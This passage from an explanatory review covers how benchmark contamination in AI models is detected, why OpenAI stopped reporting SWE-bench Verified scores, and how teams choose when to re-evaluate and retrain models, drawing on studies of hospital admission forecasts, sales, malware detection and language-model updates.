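The assumption about order can also fail. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, found that one model preferred the published order of PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, but so did BLIP-2, an older model without medical training. The preference disappeared when the researchers started from a different order, and they attributed it to the way the published file groups questions by source slide. On another medical test, SLAKE, one model's preference for the published order persisted under the same checks. Running the test on a model that could not have seen the questions helps guard against false alarms.

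### How reliable are these tests?

Zarzecki and colleagues tried three methods of detecting overlap on 25 models, and the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases. One method, LLM dataset inference, compares the suspect questions with questions the model was not trained on. It was right in 28 of 32 controlled trials, but it wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had been trained on the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, possibly because the comparison questions differed in difficulty or style. Another method generates its own comparison text. It was right in 12 of 32 trials with about as much data as a typical benchmark contains, and in 23 of 32 with much more.

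A result of "no evidence of overlap" may only mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many questions an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting overlap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α · e))²

Here α is the share of the questions that the model has seen, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. If e is 0.5 and the model has seen 10% of the questions, the auditor needs about 2,470 questions. With 500 questions, the model would need to have seen about 22% of them. The formula is a rough guide, and it failed in the researchers' own trials when it gave small numbers of questions.

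*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can also conceal signs that the model was trained on test questions earlier. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends that auditors who find no overlap report their method and the kind of access they had. A developer who has the training data should search it directly instead of relying on these tests.

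### Why did OpenAI drop SWE-bench Verified?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the old code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

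Many of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 16% of the benchmark. Many of the hidden tests required details that the task description did not mention, so they rejected correct fixes.

The second reason is that models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description in at least some cases. This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI does not estimate how much that exposure raised their scores.

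Faulty tasks and overlap with training data make each other worse, because a faulty task can reward a model for having memorized the public solution. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included memorized information about the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because its checks had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there. It withdrew that recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, a problem separate from overlap.

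### Private, newer and replaced questions

A private test is the most direct protection. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, although these tasks are expensive to produce. Outsiders cannot easily check private questions for faults, and the questions may leak if the auditor sends them to a model that another company runs. For public tests, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive codes that let developers filter the test out of their training data. A canary string does not help if someone copies a question without the string.

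Auditors can also use questions written after the developer collected the training data. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes researchers testing models on competition problems published after the models' training data ended. This protection lasts only until the next data collection, so a model retrained every week would need new questions every week. A new question can also be a reworded version of an old one. The RepliQA test reduces this risk because its questions are about invented facts. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used RepliQA because its questions could not have been in the training data of any model in the study.

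Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing questions continuously or drawing them at random from a growing pool. They also suggest reporting a related test alongside the main one, since a gain on only one of the two tests may come from overlap.

Replacing questions makes it harder to compare versions of a model. Suppose the old version scored 70% on January's questions and the new one scores 75% on June's. The model may have improved, or June's questions may be easier. The developer can check by running the old version on June's questions too. If it scores 74%, the new version is only one point better, and with a few hundred questions that difference could be due to chance. This comparison works only if the developer has kept the old version and neither version has trained on June's questions.

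## How are schedules for re-evaluation and retraining justified?

A retraining schedule balances the harm from an outdated model against the expense and risk of retraining. If a team seldom retrains, its model falls further behind the data. Retraining more often means spending more on computing, labelling and testing, and exposing users to more new versions that may contain errors. Re-evaluation, which means testing the current model on recent data, is usually much cheaper than retraining, so a team can do it more often.

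### Four retraining policies

A team can retrain on a fixed calendar, such as every month, or in response to a drift alarm, which is raised when a statistical test detects a change in the data. ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, keeps a window of recent inputs, labels or model errors and raises an alarm when the averages of the window's older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain. A team can also retrain when measured performance falls below a threshold, or it can forecast the costs of retraining and of keeping the old model and choose the cheaper option.

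| Policy | What the team needs to know | Effect of delayed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | How quickly the model usually becomes outdated | The newest data is not ready for training |
| Drift alarm | How large a change matters | An alarm based on inputs is on time, but retraining has to wait |
| Fall in performance | The correct answers and the lowest acceptable score | The alarm comes late |
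| Cost forecast | Past performance, the cost of an error and the cost of retraining | The forecast relies on older results |

Labels can take a long time to arrive. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, show how the delays add up. In their system, labels arrive 800 items late, and retraining requires labels for 70% of a window of 2,700 items collected after the change. The earliest possible retraining is therefore about 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 items after the change. The new model then goes through two trial stages, each of which waits another 800 items for labels. The trials take 3,700 items in total, so they end about 6,390 items after the change. If the data changes again before then, the new model is already out of date when it passes.

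Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, delayed labels by up to ten batches of 200 flights and found that their policy worked about as well as it did without the delay. This is weak evidence, because their model was barely better than chance at predicting late flights.

### A simple rule for the interval

A simplified calculation shows how the two costs determine the best interval. It is an illustration, not a tested method. Suppose that t weeks after retraining, the model's extra errors cost gt per week, and that each retraining costs c. If the team retrains every T weeks, the extra errors cost gT²/2 over each interval, so the average weekly cost is

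gT/2 + c/T

The first term rises with T and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

T = √(2c/g)

Suppose the weekly cost of errors rises by g = $100 every week and retraining costs c = $5,000. The best interval is then √(2c/g) = √100 = 10 weeks. If each update also causes an expected $15,000 of damage, for example through negative flips, c rises to $20,000 and the best interval doubles to 20 weeks, so a team that counts only its computing bill will retrain too often.

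The estimates don't need to be exact. With c = 0.5, the average weekly cost is 0.1 at the best interval and 0.125 at either 5 or 20 weeks. A team that overestimated g by a factor of four would retrain twice as often as it should, but its average cost would be only 25% higher. The team can estimate g by testing old versions of the model on later data, as in comparisons of retraining intervals at hospitals.

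The rule assumes that errors grow steadily and that retraining removes them completely. It does not suit sudden changes, which may come the day after a scheduled retraining or not at all. For sudden changes, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when the probability of a change exceeds the cost of retraining divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. If keeping an outdated model would cost $50,000, the threshold is 10% when retraining costs $5,000 and 40% when it costs $20,000. In practice, according to the paper, teams choose thresholds that seem reasonable or match what they did before.

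### Estimating staleness cost with CARA

The harm done by an outdated model depends on how people use it. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If studio flat prices change, the agency's pricing model becomes less accurate overall, but retraining would do little for these customers.

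Their method, CARA (Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm), estimates the staleness cost from recent labelled examples. For each customer query q, it averages the model's losses on those examples, giving more weight to the ones that resemble q:

ψ(q) = (1/n) Σ sim(q, x) · ℓ(x, y)

Here n is the number of examples, sim(q, x) is the similarity between the query and an example, and ℓ(x, y) is the model's loss on that example. CARA adds up the results for all current queries, then repeats the calculation with the data the model was trained on and subtracts that total. The subtraction prevents needless retraining when customers merely start asking harder questions, since those questions would be just as hard for a new model.

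CARA has three versions. The first retrains when the current staleness cost exceeds a threshold, the second when the total staleness cost since the last retraining exceeds a threshold, and the third at a fixed interval. Each version uses the threshold or interval with the lowest total cost in a search over past data.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA on electricity prices in New South Wales, over a range of retraining costs. Two drift detectors triggered an average of 20 and 11.6 retrainings, while CARA's threshold version triggered 2.4. The best possible schedule, which can only be calculated afterwards, also averaged 2.4. CARA's total cost was 8% above that schedule's, compared with 286% and 157% for the detectors and only 17% for never retraining. CARA was less accurate than the detectors (68% against 72% and 73%), so its advantage depends on retraining costs being high. The comparison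 also favours CARA because it measures staleness with CARA's own formula.

### Forecasting performance

CARA sets its threshold in advance and does not adjust it as new results arrive. Regol and colleagues developed a method that updates its forecasts at every step. They define the total cost of a schedule θ over T steps as

C(θ) = eN · (αR + Σ pe(r(t), t))

R is the number of retrainings, N is the number of predictions per step and e is the cost of an error. The time of the latest retraining is r(t), and pe(i, t) is the expected error rate at time t of a model trained at time i. The ratio α = c/(eN) is the cost of one retraining, c, divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a step wrong. If α is 0.1, retraining once costs as much as getting 10% of one step's predictions wrong.

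Suppose a model's error rates over the next four months will be 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%, which add up to 1.10. Retraining at the start of the third month would reduce the last two rates to 20% and 25%, lowering the total to 0.90. This is worthwhile if α is less than the difference, 0.20.

Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule:

R ≤ T − √(α/L)

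L is the most that the error rate on any data can change when the model is trained one step later. The proof bounds the benefit of adding one retraining to a schedule that already has R. The new model is at most T − R steps newer than the one it replaces, so its error rate differs by at most L(T − R), and it is used for at most about T − R steps. The extra retraining therefore saves at most L(T − R)², and is not worthwhile if that is less than α. With T = 8, L = 0.02 and α = 0.5, the limit is T − √(α/L) = 8 − √25 = 3 retrainings.

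The formula can be wrong when retraining costs very little, because the proof counts one step too few. With only one step, a team should retrain if doing so saves 0.1 and costs 0.09, but the formula gives a limit of 1 − √0.9 ≈ 0.05 retrainings. Adding 1 to the limit corrects this, and the published version holds whenever α is at least 4L. The limit is also loose. On one synthetic dataset, the best schedule had no retrainings once α reached about 0.5, but the formula ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96.

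The forecasting method works as follows:

1. The team trains a series of models on past data and measures each one's error rate on later data. The main experiments had 21 such measurements.
2. A linear regression learns to predict the error rate from the model's training date, the test date, the time between them and how much the average inputs have recently changed.
3. The method treats each future error rate as uncertain, with a probability distribution around the prediction.
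4. At each step, it estimates the distribution of total cost if the team retrains now and if it keeps the old model, assuming that it makes later decisions in the same way.
5. It compares the 95th percentiles of the two distributions and chooses the option with the lower one, which guards against expensive surprises.

The table shows results on the electricity data, with eight opportunities to retrain. The costs include both errors and retraining.

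| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN, sensitive setting | 1.2 | 2.39 | 1.2 | 3.32 |

On the same kind of data, the best schedule ranged from 5.6 retrainings to none depending on the cost of retraining, so the dataset alone can't determine the right interval. ADWIN does not factor in cost, so it retrained equally often whether the cost was low or high. The forecasting method came closest to the best schedule, but it retrained less than half as often as that schedule when the cost was low.

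Averaged over a range of costs, the forecasting method did best on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, a dataset of airline delays, CARA did slightly better, scoring 2.2753 against the forecasting method's 2.2865 (lower is better). On a dataset of video game reviews, only a large error in α raised the forecasting method's cost by more than 1%. But when the cost of retraining was low, the method retrained about the right number of times on that dataset but at the wrong moments, and did worse than methods that retrained more often.

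### Do these policies beat a calendar?

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared retraining on a schedule with retraining triggered by two kinds of alarm, in 3,933 runs. Each policy was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows percent accuracy after a change in simulated data, for models that were not updated between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
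|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error above a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

When the data changed once, retraining on a fixed schedule did much better than retraining in response to alarms. Random fluctuations before the change triggered 66% to 77% of the error threshold's retrainings, while ADWIN often missed gradual change. The alarms did better than the fixed schedule when the data switched back and forth, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the model also made a small update after every labelled item, all the policies performed about as well as never fully retraining. Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that labels arrived immediately. Delays would make the error-based alarms worse.

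The fixed budget also favoured retraining on a calendar, because some retrainings were always left for after the change. Without a budget, a drift alarm can avoid many retrainings. In *Modyn*, Böther and colleagues (2023) trained a model on school yearbook photographs from 1930 to 2013. A yearly schedule required 75 retrainings and gave 93.1% accuracy, while a three-year schedule required 26 and gave 92.8%. A drift alarm that adjusted its own threshold triggered 14 retrainings and gave 92.7%. Retraining whenever accuracy fell below a set threshold also worked well, but the threshold was hard to choose. On a dataset of scientific paper titles, a threshold of 75% led to 154 retrainings, while a threshold of 70% led to 12.

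Sadeghian and colleagues tested six retraining policies on 13 data streams with delayed labels. When they counted one retraining as equal to at most five wrong predictions, periodic retraining and drift alarms generally did best. When they counted it as equal to 200, no policy was consistently better than the others. These results support retraining on a fixed schedule by default when retraining is a small burden relative to errors. When the burden is large, a team should test several policies on its own past data before choosing one.

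### When a drift alarm calls for a repair

*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that a drift alarm shows that the data changed, but doesn't show that retraining will help. Dasari found significant changes in 190 of 428 inputs across 590,000 financial transactions, but no consistent fall in the model's ability to detect fraud.

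The change may also come from a fault in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares the inputs. If a sensor fails, the model's error rate rises just as it would if the world had changed. But the true inputs still relate to the right answers as they did before, so a model retrained on the faulty readings learns the wrong relation. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore check for inputs that are frozen, often missing or far outside their usual range. These checks need no labels, and they caught 99.9% of blatant corruption but only 0.5% of subtle corruption.

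Retraining on faulty data can still help if nobody fixes the fault. In a test with blatant, permanent corruption, periodic retraining made about 21,000 more correct predictions than the researchers' own system, which stopped corrupted items from triggering the drift detector. A model adapted to the fault is likely to do worse once someone fixes the fault, so retraining is a poor substitute for a repair the team can make soon.

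A Mayo Clinic team traced a drop in troponin tests to a new laboratory code, and a database reorganisation also broke one of its queries. Once a team has fixed such faults, Faust and colleagues advise it to ignore input changes that hardly affect predictions, but always to retrain if a significant loss of performance persists.

### How often should a model be re-evaluated?

Faust and colleagues checked their model's inputs and predictions every Monday and Thursday, usually in 5 to 10 minutes. They chose Monday to catch problems from the weekend and Thursday to leave time for repairs before the next weekend.

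Measuring accuracy takes longer because the team has to collect enough labels. If a model's error rate is 10% and a team labels 500 predictions a week, the measured rate will often be off by 1.3 percentage points or more by chance. A real rise to 12% could easily go unnoticed in one week. Combining four weeks of labels halves the uncertainty.

Frequent testing increases the risk of false alarms. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, and the average number is 2.6. If every alarm led to a $20,000 retraining, a model that didn't need retraining would cost about $52,000 a year to retrain. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) notes that the problem is less severe when successive tests share some of their data, but the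 false alarm rate is still much higher than intended.

Testing many inputs at once has the same effect. The Mayo Clinic model has 126 inputs, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about six on average even if nothing had changed. The team's monitoring page therefore shows how important each input is to the model, so people can investigate the important ones first.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the year's tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each weekly test. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm to at most 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. The team must also decide in advance how many tests to run.

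Sequential tests let a team check a model as often as it likes. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 10%. A score starts at 1, doubles after each error and falls to 8/9 of its value after each correct prediction. At an error rate of 10%, the score stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The probability that it will ever reach 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so a team that raises an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however long it keeps checking. If the error rate rises to 20%, a score that starts at 1 will typically reach 20 after about 70 labelled predictions. The alarm takes longer if the score has fallen during a long period of good performance.

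*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses a related betting method to calculate a lower limit on a model's error rate that remains valid however often someone checks it. Ordinary tests can give many false alarms when they are repeated as data arrive. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between identical streams of data, testing for a difference after every new pair of observations. Two ordinary tests gave 64 and 57 false alarms, while a sequential test gave none.

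When labels are missing, a team can estimate which predictions are likely to have large errors and test whether the share of such predictions is growing. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proves that this approach limits false alarms, as long as it wrongly flags accurate predictions no more often in use than in calibration. A change in the data can break that condition, so the team should still label a sample periodically.

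A statistically significant change may also be too small to matter. Over two years, the Mayo Clinic model's average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day. The trend was highly significant, but Faust and colleagues considered it small in practice and described the model as stable. A team should therefore decide in advance how large a loss of performance would justify action.

### How often should training data be audited?

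None of these studies provides direct evidence on how often to audit training data. The Mayo Clinic's twice-weekly checks covered the data the model received in use, not its training set. Any claim that audits should be monthly or yearly therefore rests on judgement or on a regulator's requirements.

Linking audits to events makes more sense than linking them to dates. New data can affect a model only once someone trains on it, so the natural time to inspect it is before each training run. Older data needs another audit when someone changes the label definitions, discovers that a supplier is unreliable or develops a better detection method.

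Audits add to the cost of each update, but they can make frequent retraining more worthwhile. In the example with a 20-week interval, each update cost $5,000 and caused an expected $15,000 of damage. Suppose an audit costs $1,250 and reduces the expected damage to $5,000. The total cost per update falls from $20,000 to $11,250, and the best interval shortens from 20 weeks to 15.

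## Does more frequent retraining make predictions more reliable?

Researchers can compare retraining intervals by replaying old records. They move through the data in date order, retraining one copy of a model weekly and another monthly, for example, and score each copy on the records that come next. In these comparisons, frequent retraining mainly improves calibration, and it helps most where the data is changing. In stable conditions, an old model often does as well as a new one, and retraining on too few labels can make a model worse.

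### Two hospitals in Western Australia

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared ten retraining schedules on 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital. Their model estimates each child's probability of admission from what the triage nurse records on arrival. Adding up a day's probabilities gives a forecast of the beds needed, so three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give a forecast of 1.2 beds. The bed error is the average gap between this forecast and the actual number of admissions, which was about 38 a day. The table covers the five years from July 2019 to June 2024.

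| Retraining | AUROC | Mean bed error | Median bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Every 2 months | 0.841 | 2.88 | 2.15 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 | 2.96 |
| Every 2 years | 0.831 | 3.94 | 2.82 |
| Every 3 years | 0.843 | 5.86 | 4.50 |
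| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 | 8.06 |

The mean bed error was three times as high without retraining as with weekly retraining. Fortnightly and monthly retraining did not differ significantly from weekly retraining, but every longer interval had a significantly higher error. Each retraining took only about five minutes on the hospital's computers, so a monthly schedule would mainly reduce the work of checking and releasing new versions.

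The pattern has exceptions. Retraining every three months gave a higher mean error than retraining every six, but a lower median, so a few very bad weeks probably explain the higher mean. Retraining every two years gave lower mean and median errors than retraining every year. The data cover one hospital and one sequence of events, so a schedule can do well because a retraining happens to fall at a useful time, such as soon after the large COVID-19 wave of early 2022. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* also reports that timing affected accuracy when the number of updates was the same.

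The benefit of retraining was small at first and grew over several years. In 2019, the bed error was 2.73 for the model that was never retrained and 2.47 for the one retrained weekly. By 2024, the figures were 10.6 and 1.78. A trial lasting only a few months could have made retraining look hardly worthwhile. Even weekly retraining did not prevent larger errors when the number of visits swung suddenly. The weekly model's error averaged 5.01 in the third quarter of 2021, when visits varied most, and 1.32 in the second quarter of 2024.

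In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023 at a second Western Australian hospital, which treats both adults and children. They compared a model trained once, on data from 2016 and 2017, with versions retrained quarterly and half-yearly. The fixed model had an average bed error of 7.42, while the retrained versions had errors of 4.02 and 4.48. The paper's abstract gives 4.02 for quarterly retraining and 4.48 for half-yearly retraining, but its results table and main text reverse these figures.

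A more careful comparison did not detect a difference between the two schedules. Both versions retrain on the same data before the first and third quarters, so an extra retraining can matter only in the second and fourth. The researchers compared the gap between the versions in the second and fourth quarters with the gap in the first and third. The estimated effect on bed error was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.46. The interval rules out a large effect but not a modest one in either direction.

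The two hospitals' bed errors are not directly comparable. At the second hospital, the fixed model's error on its training data averaged only 0.035 beds a day. With about 180 visits a day, chance alone would put the daily forecast off by several beds, so overestimates and underestimates must largely cancel out in that average. By this measure, the second hospital's forecasts got worse over the six years even with retraining, although the retrained models' AUROC improved.

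### Why calibration decays before ranking

At the children's hospital, the model retrained every three years ranked patients as well as the one retrained weekly, with an AUROC of 0.843, but its bed error was more than twice as large. This pattern is common in medicine. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 studies of clinical models over time. Calibration deteriorated in all 11 studies that measured it, but ranking deteriorated in only three of the 12 that measured it.

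As in influenza season, a change that raises every patient's odds in the same proportion makes a model's probabilities too low but leaves its ranking alone. Suppose the share of patients who need admission rises from one in five to one in three, while admitted patients as a group look the same as before, and so do discharged ones. The odds of admission have doubled, from 1:4 to 1:2. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds double too:

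new odds = old odds × (1/2) / (1/4) = 2 × old odds

A patient whose risk was 10% now has a risk of 18%, and one whose risk was 50% now has a risk of 67%. The old model's bed forecasts are therefore too low, but its AUROC does not change, because patients who have the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients who don't.

Ranking gets worse when patients' risks change by different amounts, for example if the hospital starts admitting every infant with a fever but treats older children as before. At the children's hospital, the fixed model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from about 15% to 20%. In the review by Guo and colleagues, the three studies that found worse ranking all used records from the same medical centre, and two of them linked the decline to a new record-keeping system.

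A uniform change is easy to correct. Intercept recalibration adds one constant to the logarithm of every patient's odds and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the example, the constant is ln 2, or about 0.69. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes tests of several ways to update a model for hospitalised COVID-19 patients. All the methods clearly improved calibration and gave similar AUROCs, and changing only the intercept worked almost as well as a more flexible recalibration.

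Recalibrating a model does not always restore its accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of risk after surgery for ten years, updating each one when monitoring showed its calibration had slipped. The updates stabilised calibration for the models of death and pneumonia but did not restore their accuracy. The model of hospital readmission was recalibrated six times and recovered both calibration and accuracy.

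### When a newer model is no better

Yuan, Luk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, predicted whether infections in Oxfordshire would resist each of seven antibiotics. They trained models on data from 2017 to 2021, then compared three ways to predict resistance in 2023: keeping the original models, updating them incrementally with 2022 data, and retraining from scratch on data from 2017 to 2022. All three gave similar results.

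This is what one would expect, because conditions were stable. Resistance rates had barely changed, and for most of the antibiotics the most useful input was how recently the patient had carried bacteria resistant to the same drug. The relation between that input and resistance is unlikely to change much in a year. If neither the inputs nor their relation to the answers has changed, another year of data only enlarges the sample, and going from five years to six reduces random error in the model's estimates by only about 9% (1 − √(5/6)). Retraining also could not supply missing information, such as which antibiotics patients had received outside hospital.

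The study could easily have missed a small difference, because each test year had only about 700 infections. The AUROCs for 2022 ranged from 0.68 to 0.74, each with a margin of error of 0.04 or more.

A newer model can also be worse if it has too few labels to learn from. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from a 2015 survey of US high school students and applied it to four later surveys. The score's AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 through 2023, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. Models built from the immediately preceding survey were not reliably better calibrated.

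When the researchers refitted the whole score on 250 new records, which typically included only 19 to 27 reported attempts, the AUROC fell by about 0.04. In all 50 repetitions for every survey, adjusting only the intercept on the same records gave better results than refitting. With 1,000 records, adjusting the intercept was still better in at least 96% of repetitions. In 2021, when the original score was already well calibrated, updating it with small samples mainly added random error. Teams that retrain only on the labels collected since the last update are particularly at risk, because retraining more often leaves them with fewer labels each time.

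Large samples do not guarantee that frequent retraining helps either. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Simon and colleagues that used about 13.1 million healthcare visits and found no consistent gain from rebuilding a suicide-risk model every year. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a study in which Davis and colleagues tested a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, retraining the model once and recalibrating it twice, using monitoring to decide when, gave better calibration than retraining it every year.

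### Sales, servers and malware

Sales forecasts can also remain accurate for a long time without retraining. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten kinds of model on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Zanotti trained each model on all the products in a dataset together and tested intervals from one week to a full year without retraining.

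For forecasts of a single number, retraining less often usually did little harm. Even without retraining, most models' errors rose by less than 5%. On the Walmart data, the differences between schedules were not statistically significant. On the weekly data, retraining at some longer intervals was significantly better than retraining every week. One likely reason is that a model still receives the latest sales figures as inputs even when its weights are a year old.

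Forecasts of the range of possible sales worsened faster than single-number forecasts when the model was retrained less often. On the Walmart data, they became steadily worse as the time between retrainings grew, by up to 5% or 6%. The best retraining interval for a typical Walmart product was three to four weeks for single-number forecasts but about two weeks for ranges. This resembles the hospital results, in which the model's probabilities needed attention before its ranking did. Zanotti warns that demand in both datasets was fairly stable, so the results may not apply where demand is changing.

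Retraining can also make plans harder to keep, because a new version of the model may change the forecast for a week that a shop has already prepared for. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that retraining less often did not make forecasts less stable and may have made them more stable. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of demand for computer capacity, reports that retraining in response to a drift alarm halved the number of retrainings compared with a monthly schedule, mostly without a significant difference in error.

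Malware detection is a stronger case for frequent retraining because attackers keep changing their software. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), models retrained at every interval were much more accurate on average than fixed ones, and models retrained only after a drift alarm did about as well. *McNdroid* (2026), which covers 12 years of Android apps, also reports that detectors become less reliable as malware evolves.

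Better inputs can partly replace retraining even here. *TIF* (2025) describes a way to train detectors to rely on features that remain useful over time. Without any new labels, detectors trained this way on apps from 2014 performed almost as well throughout 2015 as versions retrained every month. The monthly versions had an unrealistic advantage, because the test assumed experts had labelled each month's apps in time for the next retraining.

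The time needed to release a new version limits how often a team can retrain. In one of Dasari's simulations, training and deployment took 520 steps, and no retraining could start until the previous one was finished. A team that planned to retrain every 500 steps would have to skip every second retraining because the one before it would still be in progress.

### Updating language models

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so developers have a strong reason to update an existing one instead, which is called continual pre-training. But training on new text can erase what the model learned from old text, a problem known as forgetting.

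Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TiC-LM* on 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the first month, then updated them every month. For comparison, they trained a new model from scratch about every two years on all the months available. The table shows how much worse each approach was at predicting text than a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. A value of 0.08 means about 8% higher perplexity, and a negative value means the approach did better.

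| Approach | Total training tokens | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, new text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Monthly, half new and half old text | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| The same, with smaller weight changes in later months | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| From scratch about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

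Monthly updates on new text alone gave the best predictions for the current month but the worst for older months. Mixing in old text, a technique called replay, prevented most of this forgetting. With replay and smaller weight changes in later months, the updated model predicted old text as well as the series trained from scratch, predicted current text better, and used 2.6 times less computing.

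On a set of 22 general tests, the models updated monthly scored between 48.8 and 50.1, below the 50.6 scored by the last model trained from scratch. The experiment changed both the training method and the update interval, so it does not show how much of the gain on recent text came from more frequent updates alone.

Replay usually draws old examples at random, so it can waste training on text that the model still predicts well. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a schedule like those used for flashcards, which repeats examples sooner if the model predicts them poorly.

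### Recent data or all past data?

A team has to choose which data to train on as well as when to retrain. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) explains that a sliding window keeps only the newest data, while full-history retraining uses everything collected so far. Including older data reduces random error by making the sample larger, but it also biases the model towards conditions that no longer exist.

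A simple illustration shows the trade-off. Suppose a hospital estimates its current admission rate from the last W weeks, with n patients a week, while the true rate rises by d each week. The average record is W/2 weeks old, so the estimate is too low by about dW/2. If p is the admission rate, random error adds a variance of p(1 − p)/(nW). The expected squared error is therefore

(dW/2)² + p(1 − p)/(nW)

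and it is smallest when

W = (2p(1 − p)/(nd²))^(1/3)

If the rate is about 20% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, with 1,000 patients a week, the best window is about seven weeks. If the rate rises a tenth as fast, the best window is about 32 weeks. A prediction model involves estimating many more numbers than a single rate, so it generally needs a longer window. A window shorter than a year also leaves out some seasons, which matters at a children's hospital that sees a third more patients a day in August than in January.

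When a model is retrained on all past data, it responds more slowly to recent changes as that data accumulates. At the second Western Australian hospital, each retraining used all earlier visits. The newest quarter made up about 12% of the training set at the first retraining in 2018 and about 4% by mid-2022. Williams and colleagues suggest that large recent changes were therefore under-represented, which may explain why the bed error grew despite retraining.

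The best choice can differ between subjects within one model. The next table shows Li and colleagues' results for text from the current period, on the same scale as before.

| Subject | New text only | Half old text | Equal share from every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on Stack Overflow, a programming site | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Manuals for PyTorch (software released in 2016) | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
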